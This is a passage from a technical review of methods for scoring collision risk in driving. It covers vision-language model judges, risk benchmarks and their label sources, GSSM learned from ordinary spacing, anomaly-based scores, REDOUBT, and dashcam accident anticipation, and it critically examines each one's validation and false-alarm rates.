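The fourth method, distillation, uses the large model only as a teacher. Cheng and colleagues had a vision-language model judge every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or unsafe, and trained a small classifier on its answers. The classifier works on a compressed description of the scene, z, which comes from a second network that can also predict how the scene will develop. For each z the classifier returns a margin g(z), which is positive for safe scenes and negative for unsafe ones. To look ahead, the system adds up the margins over the next 50 predicted steps:

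V(z_t) = Σ_{k=0}^{50} γ^k g(z_{t+k}),

where γ, at most 1, can give later steps less weight.

The small classifier takes 9.44 milliseconds per decision. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which Cheng and colleagues queried over the internet for comparison, took 2,917 milliseconds. On scenes like those in training, the classifier labeled 89.5% of frames correctly and GPT-5-mini 94.1%. In the ambulance scenes, the classifier warned 1.5 seconds before the marked start of the hazard, compared with 0.05 seconds for GPT-5-mini.

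The small network's early warnings came with more false alarms. The reported accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 25% of the safe frames in the ambulance scenes, compared with about 2% for GPT-5-mini. Some of these flags may be early warnings, if frames just before the marked start count as safe. In 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, the network flagged 8.29% of frames. A filter that switches the alarm on at one threshold and off only at a safer threshold cut this to 0.98%. The network's output is a judgement about broken social rules, not a collision probability, and the classifier can also learn its teacher model's mistakes.

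### Delay, unstable answers and invented hazards

GPT-5-mini took 2.9 seconds to answer, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 58 m. Running a model locally can shorten the delay, but not always enough. On a data-centre processor, an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.35 seconds to write out the full chain of reasoning that Liu and colleagues ask for. Even if the model had started at the first clue, the hazard would have come into view before the answer was complete in more than half of their scenarios. A 4-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, only 0.14 seconds less than the median time between the first clue and the hazard coming into view. Delay matters much less when engineers use the rating to search stored recordings.

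Answers also change with details that have little to do with danger. Explaining the thresholds doubled Gemini's accuracy on NuRisk but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 30% to 25%. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that answers can also stay the same when they should change. They built 60 pairs of nearly identical road photographs and asked models for the best action in each photograph. A model that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would get both photographs right in 36% of pairs. Almost every model got fewer pairs right than this calculation predicts from its own accuracy. The models probably responded to the general look of the scene and missed the detail that mattered.

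Vision-language models also invent hazards, and this is hard to correct. Liu and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for avoiding risk claims that the scene does not support, where 1 is best. Seven models averaged between 0.02 and 0.13 before special training, so nearly all their answers contained serious unsupported claims. After training, the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.26.

The wording of the prompt can make a model invent more hazards. When the prompt required the 8-billion-parameter model to name a clue before the risk, its score for avoiding inventions fell from 0.18 to 0.04. A model that has to name a clue will probably name one even if the images contain none. In a live warning system, each invented hazard could cause a false alarm.

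### Where the benchmarks get their correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with correct answers, and the value of a score on it depends on where those answers come from. NuRisk computes them with a formula, and Drive-P2D takes them from people. Liu and colleagues' dataset, PotentialRiskQA, combines expert summaries with marks from another model. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcomes of simulated encounters with emergency vehicles.

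| Benchmark | Size | Source of the correct answer | Models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuRisk, Gao and colleagues | 1.1 million samples from about 2,900 scenarios | Formula using distance and TTC | 7, plus fine-tuned versions | 33% from images, 41% after fine-tuning, 92% with motion data as text |
| Drive-P2D, Tang and colleagues | 6,650 questions | Two drivers, with a third to settle disagreements | 11 | 64.8% on average (GPT-4.1) |
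| PotentialRiskQA, Liu and colleagues | 523 scenarios | Expert summaries, with a model as judge | 7, before and after training | 0.45 out of 1 for identifying the hazard |
| SIREN-Bench, Zhu and colleagues | 105 videos | Simulated outcome | 5 | 70.5% (Qwen3.5-9B) |

The best results in the table are not comparable because they come from different tasks. They also come from models that are small or old by late 2026. The strongest commercial systems in these tests are GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and no model in SIREN-Bench or PotentialRiskQA has more than 12 billion parameters. Larger and newer models may well score higher.

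### The NuRisk label and circular validation

NuRisk scores distance and TTC separately, each in both the lengthwise and sideways directions. The project's code page, TUM-AVS's *NuRisk*, lists the thresholds. A distance of at least 5 m scores 5, one from 3 m up to 5 m scores 4, and the scores fall to 0 below 0.3 m. A TTC of at least 5 seconds scores 5, one from 3 up to 5 seconds scores 4, and one below 0.15 seconds scores 0.

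The first entry in *Nurisk ICRA2026*, the published dataset, concerns a road user ahead of the ego vehicle and to its left. The gap is 7.31 m lengthwise and 10.03 m sideways, so both distances score 5 and their average is 5. The lengthwise gap is closing at 1.97 m/s, which gives a TTC of 3.71 seconds and a score of 4. The sideways gap is closing at 0.53 m/s, which gives about 19 seconds and a score of 5. The two TTC scores average 4.5. The formula takes the mean of the two averages and rounds down:

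risk level = ⌊(5 + 4.5)/2⌋ = ⌊4.75⌋ = 4, or "low risk".

This calculation does not take into account whether a collision followed. A model that returns 4 for this scene has reproduced the formula, but even matching the formula on all 1.1 million samples would not show whether scenes at level 1 lead to more crashes than scenes at level 4. Validation is circular when agreement with answers computed from a formula is treated as evidence that a model recognises danger. The freeway network *hia-gat*, which also learned from formula labels, has the same limitation.

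The formula is also a questionable guide to danger. In the example, the lengthwise gap closes after 3.71 seconds, when the two road users are still about 8 m apart sideways. If both kept their speed and direction, a car would be well past before the sideways gap closed, so the ordinary TTC is infinite.

In another entry in the dataset, a road user is 3.73 m directly behind the ego vehicle and falling back at almost 2 m/s. Its sideways distance and sideways TTC are therefore both zero, and each scores 0. The distance scores of 4 and 0 average 2, and the TTC scores of 5 and 0 average 2.5. The result rounds down to 2, or "high risk", so a model that gave a lower risk because the gap is growing would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues checked a sample of labels against human annotations, but they do not report how often the two agreed.

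Gemini-2.5-Flash reached the 92% in the table when it was given the positions, speeds and accelerations as text, along with the thresholds, which is nearly everything it needed to work out the formula. It still reached 91% with a single diagram instead of a sequence showing how the scene developed, so the extra pictures added almost nothing. An ordinary program can do the same calculation in far less than the 27 seconds Gemini took.

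NuRisk tests whether a model can recover distances and speeds from pictures, and the low scores without motion data show that this was the hard part. The fine-tuned model estimated the lengthwise distance to within half a metre in 34% of cases, and the lengthwise TTC to within half a second in 27%. Because the diagrams show road users as coloured shapes, with no brake lights or gestures, the benchmark can't measure whether a model notices hazards that can't be detected from geometry alone. Those hazards were the reason for using a vision-language model.

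### Answers from drivers

Drive-P2D uses photographs taken from the front of a car, so it can include such hazards. Its questions cover the most important object, the state of an object, the weather and light, special factors such as roadworks or accidents, the best action, and whether a proposed action is safe. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

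Two annotators also rated each scene's risk from 1 to 5. Tang and colleagues never asked the models for this rating. They used it only to select high-risk scenes, those with an average rating of at least 4, so a scene rated 5 by one annotator and 3 by the other counts as high-risk. These scenes supply about 1,600 of the questions, and average scores on them were higher than on the full set.

The question closest to a risk rating is whether a proposed action is safe. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered it correctly in 55% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 52%, while the other nine models ranged from 30% to 50%. On special scene factors, GPT-4.1 scored highest at 46%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 26%. These questions can have several correct options, which makes them harder to get fully right. Even so, models that overlook roadworks or an accident in about half of the questions offer little of the advantage over geometric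 measures that was supposed to justify using them.

The benchmark avoids NuRisk's circularity, but it still uses human opinion as its standard, so it has the same limits as other rating studies. The drivers' and models' ratings were also based on single photographs, which don't show how quickly a gap is closing.

### A model as judge

Liu and colleagues ask for an explanation, which a program can't check against a list of correct options. For each scenario, two experts first wrote a summary of the clue, the hazard and the link between them. Three AI models then drafted, checked and merged a detailed reference answer. Experts reviewed 10% of the results and sent back 3.8% of the ones they reviewed.

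Another model, Qwen-VL-max, grades each answer. It receives the images, the reference and the answer, and gives a mark from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (fully correct). Liu and colleagues rescale the marks to between 0 and 1. This method, known as model-as-judge scoring, is cheap and can accept a correct answer worded differently from the reference, but it adds the judge's own errors to the result.

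Qwen models checked the reference answers, served as the judge and made up three of the seven systems tested, so the judge is related to some of the models it grades. If the Qwen models all miss the same kind of clue, it may be missing from both the reference and the answer, and the judge would not take off marks. Comparing a sample of the judge's marks with experts' marks would show how serious this problem is, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

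Before special training, the seven models scored between 0.22 and 0.36 for identifying the hazard, which is close to the mark for "weakly correct". Training raised the range to 0.27–0.45. The test set has only about 78 scenarios, so the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rise from 0.36 to 0.39 is well within the margin of error. The same model improved much more clearly at recommending a suitable action, from 0.60 to 0.81. It may have learned that slowing down is usually the right advice without getting much better at identifying the hazard.

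That would be a good strategy on this dataset, because every scenario leads to a collision or a near-collision. The test therefore cannot measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous drives from uneventful ones.

### Simulated outcomes

SIREN-Bench has both safe and dangerous scenes, and its labels depend on what happened in the simulation. Zhu and colleagues simulated seven kinds of encounter, such as an ambulance crossing a red light or passing between two queues of cars. They recorded 15 videos of each from the emergency vehicle's front camera. The models classified each video as normal, a near-miss or a collision. Each model gave two predictions per video, and the more severe one counted.

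Zhu and colleagues report accuracy, precision and F1, which combines precision and recall. These figures are consistent with a test set of 74 normal videos, 25 near-misses and 6 collisions. They also let us calculate how many videos each model put in each class, with the number correct in brackets.

| Model | Normal | Near-miss | Collision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 105 (74) | 0 | 0 | 70.5% |
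| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 57 (49) | 0 | 48 (3) | 49.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38 (32) | 64 (18) | 3 (0) | 47.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 10 (9) | 80 (19) | 15 (0) | 26.7% |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 0 or 1 (0) | 104 (24) | 0 or 1 (0) | 22.9% |

The most accurate model classified every video as normal. MiniCPM detected three of the six collisions but raised 45 false collision alarms. InternVL was less accurate than both, but it was the only model that correctly classified a substantial number of both normal videos and near-misses.

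Outcome labels avoid the circularity of NuRisk, but they depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. The models also classify the whole video, so they may only need to recognise a collision that has already happened, which is easier than predicting one. The set contains only six collisions, so correctly identifying one more would raise a model's recall for collisions by 17 percentage points.

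## Scores learned from ordinary driving and tested on recorded crashes

A model can score risk without danger labels if it learns what ordinary driving looks like and treats certain departures from it as risky. Ordinary driving data is plentiful, and the model only has to predict something that sensors can measure, such as the gap between two cars. Jiao and colleagues took this approach with the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They trained it without crash or risk labels and then tested it on recordings of 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes.

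### The case for uneventful traffic

Jiao (2026) argues in a doctoral dissertation on the same work, *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, that encounters without a collision provide more information for learning collision risk than encounters with one. Crashes are too few to cover the variety of traffic. SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving, recorded 1,942 crashes. Dividing them among the 45 combinations of five kinds of encounter, three kinds of lighting and three road surfaces leaves an average of 43 for each, and far fewer for the unusual ones. Ordinary encounters can supply many examples of most combinations.

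The same measurement can indicate different levels of risk in different situations. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, note that a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds may be dangerous at motorway speed but not when two drivers cooperate over a lane change. A post-encroachment time of 2 seconds may be risky between cars but common between cyclists. According to Jiao, fewer than 6% of road accidents happen on high-speed motorways and more than 67% in urban areas, where people follow, merge, turn and cross within a few hundred metres. A single threshold is unlikely to suit all of these movements.

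Learning a risk score from ordinary driving can help only if crashes have something in common with ordinary driving. Jiao argues that collisions usually develop through a series of increasingly intense interactions, which can last seconds or even minutes, and rarely come from one sudden mistake. If that is right, a model can learn from ordinary interactions and extrapolate to dangerous ones. The argument applies less well to crashes in which a driver falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic.

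### Spacing in context

GSSM rests on two assumptions that Jiao and colleagues set out in the 2024 paper. The first is that in a given context, less space between two road users always means more risk. The second is that conflicts and collisions are extreme cases of ordinary encounters, so their rarity in a given context indicates how serious they are.

Context here means all the information the model receives about the encounter except the gap between the vehicles, which the model has to predict. In the basic version, context consists of the other 12 of the 13 motion features described earlier. It includes the direction to the other vehicle because drivers accept much less room beside them than in front.

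TTC is a special case of this scheme. Its only context is the closing speed, and a fixed TTC threshold sets a minimum spacing for each closing speed. With a threshold of 2 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the minimum is 20 m. In effect, the probability of a conflict jumps from 0 to 1 when the gap falls below 20 m. GSSM uses more context, and its probability rises gradually as the gap shrinks.

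For each context X, a neural network outputs the parameters μ and σ of a lognormal distribution of spacing. The logarithm of the spacing then follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median spacing is e^μ, and σ reflects how much drivers vary. A lognormal distribution suits distances because it allows no negative values and has a long tail of large gaps.

Training uses the gaps that drivers actually kept. If the recorded spacing is s, the loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to s:

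−ln f(s | X) = ln s + ln σ + (ln s − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π.

The squared term penalises a median far from the recorded gap, especially when σ is small. The ln σ term stops the network from avoiding this penalty by predicting a very large σ everywhere. Another term in the loss discourages sharp changes in the predicted distribution when the context changes only slightly. Without it, the network might predict a median of 20 m at one closing speed and 12 m at a speed 0.1 m/s higher, and the score would jump from frame to frame.

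*Data underlying the publication* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of training samples: highD, from drone recordings of German motorways; ArgoverseHV, from automated test cars in American cities; and SHRP2 itself.

### From spacing to score

Suppose that the present gap is s. The network's distribution gives Pr(S > s | X), the probability that an ordinary encounter in the same context has a larger gap. If n such encounters are independent of each other, the probability that all of them have a larger gap is

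Pr(S > s | X)^n.

This step comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest of many observations. Jiao and colleagues compare the reasoning to survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a patient or a machine lasts beyond a given time. Here the question is whether a gap is smaller than the smallest of n ordinary gaps. The number n measures the intensity of the conflict, since an event that stands out among 1,000 encounters is more extreme than one that stands out among ten.

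To obtain one number, GSSM finds the n at which this probability equals one half:

n = ln 0.5 / ln Pr(S > s | X).

The score is the base-10 logarithm of n:

score = log10[ln 0.5 / ln Pr(S > s | X)].

For example, in a context with a median spacing of 20 m and σ = 0.5, the log of a 5 m spacing is 2.77 standard deviations below the mean log spacing, so about 0.28% of ordinary encounters are at least that close. Then Pr(S > s | X) is 0.9972, n is about 249 and the score is about 2.4. This means there is an even chance that none of 249 ordinary encounters in this context would be that close. At 20 m, the probability is one half, n is 1 and the score is 0.

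The following values come from the same formula.

| Median spacing | σ | Actual spacing | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 | 40 m | 0.28 | −0.6 |
| 20 m | 0.5 | 20 m | 1 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0.5 | 10 m | 8 | 0.9 |
| 20 m | 0.5 | 5 m | 249 | 2.4 |
| 8 m | 0.5 | 5 m | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 m | 0.4 | 5 m | about 2,600 | 3.4 |
| 20 m | 0.6 | 5 m | 66 | 1.8 |

A 5 m gap is alarming where drivers usually keep 20 m, but unremarkable where they usually keep 8 m, as in a slow queue. An unusually large gap gets a negative score, so GSSM raises an alarm only when a gap is unusually small.

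In the last two rows, an error of 0.1 in σ moves n from 249 to 66 or to about 2,600. The score is this sensitive because it depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the training data contain few examples. The network learns μ and σ mainly from the many ordinary gaps, and the lognormal shape determines how likely extreme gaps are. If extreme gaps are in fact rarer or more common than that shape implies, high scores will be wrong even where the model predicts ordinary gaps very well. This doesn't change the order of scores within one context, but it can change the order between contexts, which matters because a warning system applies one threshold to all of them.

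A score of 2.4 measures how rarely drivers come this close, not the probability of a collision. Estimating that probability would require finding out how many such moments end in a crash.

### Replaying real crashes and near-crashes

The cars in SHRP2 recorded their own motion and signals from a forward-facing radar. Jiao and colleagues combined these records into trajectories seen from above, which gave the positions, speeds and headings that GSSM and the hand-written formulas need. They could then run each measure over an event as if it were happening live.

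In their test, a score should trigger an alarm during danger periods, which lead up to an impact or a closest approach, but not during safe periods, when no dangerous event is under way. Filtering left 2,591 of the original 4,875 events, including 110 crashes, and 3,777 safe periods.

The basic GSSM, which uses only the motion at the present moment, reached an AUPRC of 0.900, while the four two-dimensional formulas introduced earlier ranged from 0.700 to 0.842. GSSM therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the best formula and a perfect result. Random scores would get about 0.41 on this mixture, so even the weakest formula does much better than chance. The four don't include later formulas such as evasive acceleration, which *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines as the smallest constant relative acceleration that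 avoids contact.

GSSM's median lead time was 2.60 seconds, shorter than the 2.78 and 2.83 seconds of two of the formulas. Median lead time alone therefore doesn't support Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that GSSM consistently beats the baselines in both accuracy and timeliness. The differences are small in practice, since a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 3 m in 0.2 seconds. The median also covers only the events that a measure detects, so a formula can have a longer median because it misses sudden events.

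If a driver takes 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond, a lead time of 2.60 seconds leaves 1.3 to 1.6 seconds for braking. Braking at 8 m/s² for that long cuts speed by 37 to 46 km/h. In a near-crash, however, the 2.60 seconds are counted back from the closest approach, and the recorded driver had already braked or swerved by then. The alarm may therefore have come after the driver reacted in some events. A replay can't show how many drivers would have reacted sooner with a warning.

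### More data, more context and other kinds of encounter

GSSM needs no labels, so its developers can easily add training data, and Jiao reports that its performance improved as they did. This improvement matters for the argument about variety because a method that had learned all it could from a small sample would gain little from millions more encounters.

Adding information about weather, lighting and the road surface improved detection too. Rain and wet roads were associated with higher risk. The learned score also outperformed the formulas when Jiao and colleagues looked separately at rear-end, merging and turning encounters, although TTC and similar formulas should work best when one car follows another.

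A separate analysis estimated how much each input raised the score, and the direction of the spacing, the condition of the road surface and the motion during the preceding second had the greatest effect. The effect of direction fits Jiao's finding elsewhere in the dissertation that road users need less space when they pass side by side than when they follow one another. If the model ignored direction, it would either raise false alarms beside the car or miss short gaps in front of it.

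Attribution explains what changes GSSM's score, which is not necessarily what makes a crash more likely. In the case of road surface, the model learns how drivers behave on a wet road, and only indirectly how well tyres grip it. If drivers keep larger gaps in the wet, a short gap there is more unusual and its score goes up. But drivers who don't notice black ice keep the same gaps as on dry asphalt, so the model doesn't learn to raise the score, even though the cars need several times the distance to stop.

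### Which road user was the dangerous one?

A SHRP2 record shows that a crash or near-crash took place, but the reconstructed scene may contain several other vehicles. The test requires knowing which of them was involved, and Jiao and colleagues chose that vehicle by a vote among the measures under test.

Identifying the conflicting object by a vote among the measures is practical for thousands of events, but the measures being tested then help determine which answers count as correct. Suppose a car brakes hard for a cyclist while a van is close by in the next lane. If most measures score the van higher than the cyclist, the van is labeled the conflicting object, and each measure that reacted to it is credited with a correct alarm. If only one measure singles out the cyclist, it is outvoted and may then be counted as having missed the event. A better measure should stand out in hard cases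 like this, so the vote may hide real differences between the measures as well as overstate how accurate they all are. Human reviewers could estimate how often the vote is wrong by watching videos of a random sample of events.

The forward radar also limits the test. GSSM can score encounters in any direction, but the reconstruction contains only what the radar could detect, so vehicles approaching from behind or drifting in from beside the rear doors are largely missing. The results are therefore evidence about danger ahead of the vehicle, including the parts of merges and crossings that happen there.

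The headline figures mainly describe how well GSSM recognises near-crashes, because crashes make up only 4.2% of the 2,591 events. A measure could miss every crash and still detect nearly 96% of the danger periods. About 36% of the near-crashes in SHRP2 reached the final test set, compared with fewer than 6% of the crashes. This is probably partly because many SHRP2 crashes involve only one vehicle, such as one that leaves the road, and a measure of spacing between road users doesn't apply to those.

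That is also somewhat circular. Near-crashes are defined by rapid manoeuvres, which people make when something is suddenly too close, so a measure of unusual closeness will do well at finding them. Crashes in which nobody reacted because nobody saw the danger may look different in the seconds beforehand.

### A retest by another group

Li and colleagues, who were developing a rival method, compared GSSM with three of the same formulas on two sets of events. One set contained crashes and near-crashes from the 100-Car study, an earlier American project that followed 100 instrumented vehicles for a year. The other contained only crashes from SHRP2. For each method, they took the thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences and calculated the share of safe sequences that raised no alarm, averaged over those thresholds, which would be 5% for random guessing.

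| Method | 100-Car: safe sequences without alarm | SHRP2 crashes: safe sequences without alarm | 100-Car: lead time | SHRP2 crashes: lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 82.8% | 76.5% | 3.49 s | 2.63 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 52.0% | 3.29 s | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 44.2% | 2.94 s | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 45.0% | 3.45 s | 2.09 s |

GSSM performed as well as the formulas on the 100-Car events and much better on the SHRP2 crashes. At thresholds that caught at least 90% of the SHRP2 crashes, 93.7% of GSSM's alarms were correct, compared with 75.6% for time advantage and 70.2% for the emergency index. The figure for two-dimensional TTC is zero, which probably means that no threshold caught 90% of the crashes, since this measure is infinite whenever two road users aren't closing in on each other.

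The SHRP2 result partly answers the worry about near-crashes, because every dangerous event in that test was a crash, but the 100-Car result raises another. Some versions of GSSM were trained on SHRP2 driving. If Li and colleagues used one of those, the model had already learned the usual spacing as recorded by the same sensors, and its lead may shrink on other roads and equipment. However, Jiao and colleagues trained their 2024 measure only on lane changes on German motorways and found that it still gave effective warnings of near-crashes in the 100-Car data. The learned spacing therefore carries over to some extent, but perhaps not well enough to beat a good formula every time.

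The retest is independent only up to a point, since both sets of trajectories came from reconstructions by Jiao. For the 100-Car data, Li and colleagues also excluded safe sequences with a deceleration above 1.5 m/s². They did so to avoid hidden hazards, but firm braking at an ordinary red light goes well beyond that limit. A warning system has to stay silent at red lights too, and the test leaves out many of the moments when it would be tempted not to. (As in any balanced test, the share of correct alarms is also far higher than it would be in ordinary traffic.)

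### When unusual is not dangerous

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because "statistical unusualness and collision risk are not always equivalent". A rare arrangement of vehicles may be safe and a common one hazardous.

The quick-reacting automated follower described earlier needs a gap of only 4 m at 20 m/s. If it keeps 5 m where human drivers usually keep 20 m, GSSM gives it a score of 2.4. The gap is unusual for people, but this follower can stop in time. As automated vehicles become more common, a model trained on human spacing will be applied to more cases like this, and its developers will need to retrain it or add an input for whether a human or an automated system is driving.

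Now suppose that on a crowded motorway the median gap at 20 m/s is 15 m. Because that gap is normal for the traffic, a driver who keeps it gets a score of 0, even though a driver with a one-second response needs 5 m more. In general, GSSM can't detect a danger that drivers habitually accept or fail to see.

Jiao would answer that drivers' habits reflect a lot of knowledge about risk. People keep their distance because closeness frightens them, and the gaps they leave over millions of encounters show how much room each situation requires. If a habit often led to crashes, drivers would presumably learn to avoid it. This argument is reasonable for frequent, visible dangers but weaker for a pile-up in fog, which most drivers never experience and so never learn from.

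The replay results count against the broad version of the objection, because unusual closeness did separate dangerous moments from safe ones across thousands of real events. They can't settle the narrower version, because the test takes its safe periods from ordinary driving, where harmless but very unusual encounters are scarce, and has no label for a motorway queue that was dangerous but didn't lead to a crash. Li and colleagues tried to bring GSSM closer to collision outcomes by fine-tuning it on the order of moments within crash records, and it improved slightly.

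### Surprise as a measure of risk

The objection is more serious for scores that react to any departure from normal driving. Some researchers, for example, train a model to predict traffic and treat its errors as risk. GSSM reacts only to departures towards less space, which are also more dangerous on physical grounds.

Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, used 28,982 five-second scenes from a 640 m stretch of the US 101 freeway. Each scene contains one vehicle and up to six neighbours. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, sees the first 2.5 seconds and predicts the rest. For each vehicle at each moment, the error is

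e = position error in metres + 0.5 × speed error in m/s.

The scene's score depends on the largest error of any vehicle at any moment. An algorithm called an isolation forest then separates the most unusual scenes from the rest by splitting the data at random and noting which scenes end up alone after few splits.

Lyu and colleagues had no crashes to test against, so they compared the score with ordinary safety measures and found only weak agreement. The rank correlation was 0.31 with a measure of harsh closing, 0.30 with variation in relative speed, −0.24 with the smallest TTC and −0.16 with the smallest gap ahead. They regard this as expected, because formulas for pairs of vehicles can't capture interactions among several. That may be true, but a noisy score would also correlate weakly, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

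The method flagged 2,832 scenes, including 388 that neither a TTC limit of 1.5 seconds nor an isolation forest fed with four physical measurements had flagged. In one of these 388, the car ahead drifts sideways and the follower brakes abruptly, although the TTC never falls below the limit. This is a plausible hazard. Lyu and colleagues don't compare the other 387 with any human judgement or outcome, so it is unclear whether they are hazards too.

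Some high scores may come from errors in the data. The filter removes a scene only if a vehicle jumps by more than 10 m between frames, which at ten frames a second is a speed of 100 m/s. A false jump of 5 m would pass the filter and produce a very large prediction error. Because the score is based on the largest error in the scene, one such jump could determine it. In the scenes classed as normal, the largest difference in speed averages 18.5 m/s, or 67 km/h. This is implausible for neighbouring cars on one side of a freeway and suggests noisy tracks or a mix-up of units.

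The stability test adds little reassurance. Lyu and colleagues varied the share of scenes flagged as unusual by the isolation forest between 10% and 20%, and found that the ranking hardly changed. But this setting mainly moves the cut-off along an existing ranking. Retraining the predictor on a different part of the data would have been a harder test.

A scene can also receive a low probability simply because it is complicated. In *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), ordinary driving forms two separate groups. The model assigns a very high probability to simple manoeuvres and a much lower one to complex urban encounters. The score separates critical from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.766, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. The paper claims that the model mathematically cannot assign a high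 probability to safety-critical events, but this can hold only if the training data contains no dangerous driving habits.

### REDOUBT and the planner's own unfamiliarity

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses rarity differently. It checks the decisions of a learned planner and treats a scene as suspicious if it differs from the planner's training scenes. The danger comes from the planner's lack of training on such scenes, so a scene that is harmless for a human driver may still warrant a warning. This is a better reason to worry about unusual scenes than the assumption that danger is rare, but it makes the score specific to one planner.

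REDOUBT works on the planner's internal description of the scene, a list of numbers called z₁. It learns a flow that gradually carries points from a simple, known distribution to the distribution of these descriptions in training. To judge a new scene, it runs the flow backwards from z₁ to a starting point z₀ and calculates

log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(z_t) dt.

Here p₀ is the density of the simple distribution, and u_t is the velocity of the flow at time t. The integral measures how much the flow spreads neighbouring points apart, which lowers their density. A low result means the planner was trained on few scenes like this one. REDOUBT combines this result with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

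A second module predicts from the planned path whether the vehicle will cause a collision, leave the drivable area or depart far from what a human driver did. Actual violations are too rare to train on, so Wang and colleagues cover the vehicle with circles and impose a penalty when an obstacle enters one. The collision penalty is e^(R−d) − 1, where R is the circle's radius and d is the obstacle's distance from its centre, both in metres. With a radius of 1 m and an obstacle 0.5 m from the centre, the penalty is 0.65.

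Together, the two checks produce four cases.

| | Confident decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unfamiliar scene | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The tests used nuPlan, a large planning dataset with 73 labelled scenario types. Wang and colleagues treated the more common half of these types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. In simulations where other road users responded to the vehicle, REDOUBT distinguished the two groups with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.82 across four planners, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar scenes, it also accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones. For collisions the planner could have avoided, REDOUBT's area was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for a method that uses only the planner's confidence.

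The full system detected 90.5% of the cases that Wang and colleagues define as unsafe, while the two single-check baselines detected 55.3% and 65.7%. But the definition includes every unfamiliar scene, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation account for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, and familiar scenes with a violation account for only 1.2. A system that is good at recognising rare types of scenario will therefore score well on this test, however poorly it predicts collisions. The 90.5% is also reported without a false alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged every scene would score 100%.

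Unfamiliar scenes with a violation make up 78.6 points of the breakdown, which implies that at least four in five unfamiliar scenes ended in a violation. That would be a remarkably high failure rate for modern planners, and would strongly support the idea that unfamiliar scenes are dangerous. But the count may also include violations that the second module only predicted. A table of how often each planner actually crashed or left the road in familiar and unfamiliar scenes would show which explanation is right.

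## Scores learned from recorded crashes

GSSM was tested on crashes but not trained on them. Other scores are trained on crashes, which ties them more directly to the outcome that matters than training on human ratings or ordinary spacing does. A recording usually shows that a collision happened and when, to within a few frames, but it doesn't show when the danger began. Methods of training on crashes differ mainly in how they handle that unknown starting point.

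### A crash probability for every frame

Most of this work uses dashcam video, and researchers call the task accident anticipation. In *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos* (2016), Chan, Chen and colleagues trained a network on crash videos posted online by drivers, mostly in six Taiwanese cities. The team cut the videos into five-second clips, 620 with a crash and 1,130 without.

An object detector finds the vehicles and people in each frame. An image network converts each object and the whole frame into lists of numbers, and an attention layer sets how much weight each object gets. An LSTM then outputs a_t, the probability that a crash is coming. The system raises an alarm when a_t reaches a threshold. When Chan and colleagues gave every object the same weight instead of using attention, average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve, much like the AUPRC) fell from 73.5%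 to 52.5%.

In training, each frame of a crash clip adds the following amount to the loss:

e^(−max(0, y − t)) × (−ln a_t).

Here t is the time of the frame and y is the time of the crash. A frame of a safe clip adds −ln(1 − a_t) at full weight. *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* (2023), a survey, gives a version with the time difference in seconds. In that version, an output of 0.2 at the moment of impact costs 1.61. The same output costs 0.59 one second earlier and 0.08 three seconds earlier, so missing a distant crash costs the network little. (Chan and colleagues write the difference in frames. At 20 frames a second, taken literally, that would leave a weight of about two billionths one second before impact.)

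At a threshold that detected 80% of the crashes, the alarm came an average of 1.86 seconds before the crash, and 56% of alarms were correct. The test had 165 crash clips and 301 safe ones, which implies about 103 false alarms, or one for every three safe clips. At that rate, a driver would hear about four false alarms a minute.

The rising curve that such a network produces can also be misleading, because the crash in this dataset always falls in the last 10 of the 100 frames. Early in a clip, the crash examples carry almost no weight in training, so the safe examples push the output towards 0. Near the end, both kinds carry full weight. A network that based its output only on the frame number could therefore lower its loss by raising that output from about 1% four seconds before the crash time to 35% at the crash time, which is the share of crash clips in the training data. The same rise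 would appear in safe clips, so it wouldn't help distinguish them from crash clips, but in a plot of a single crash it would look like growing danger.

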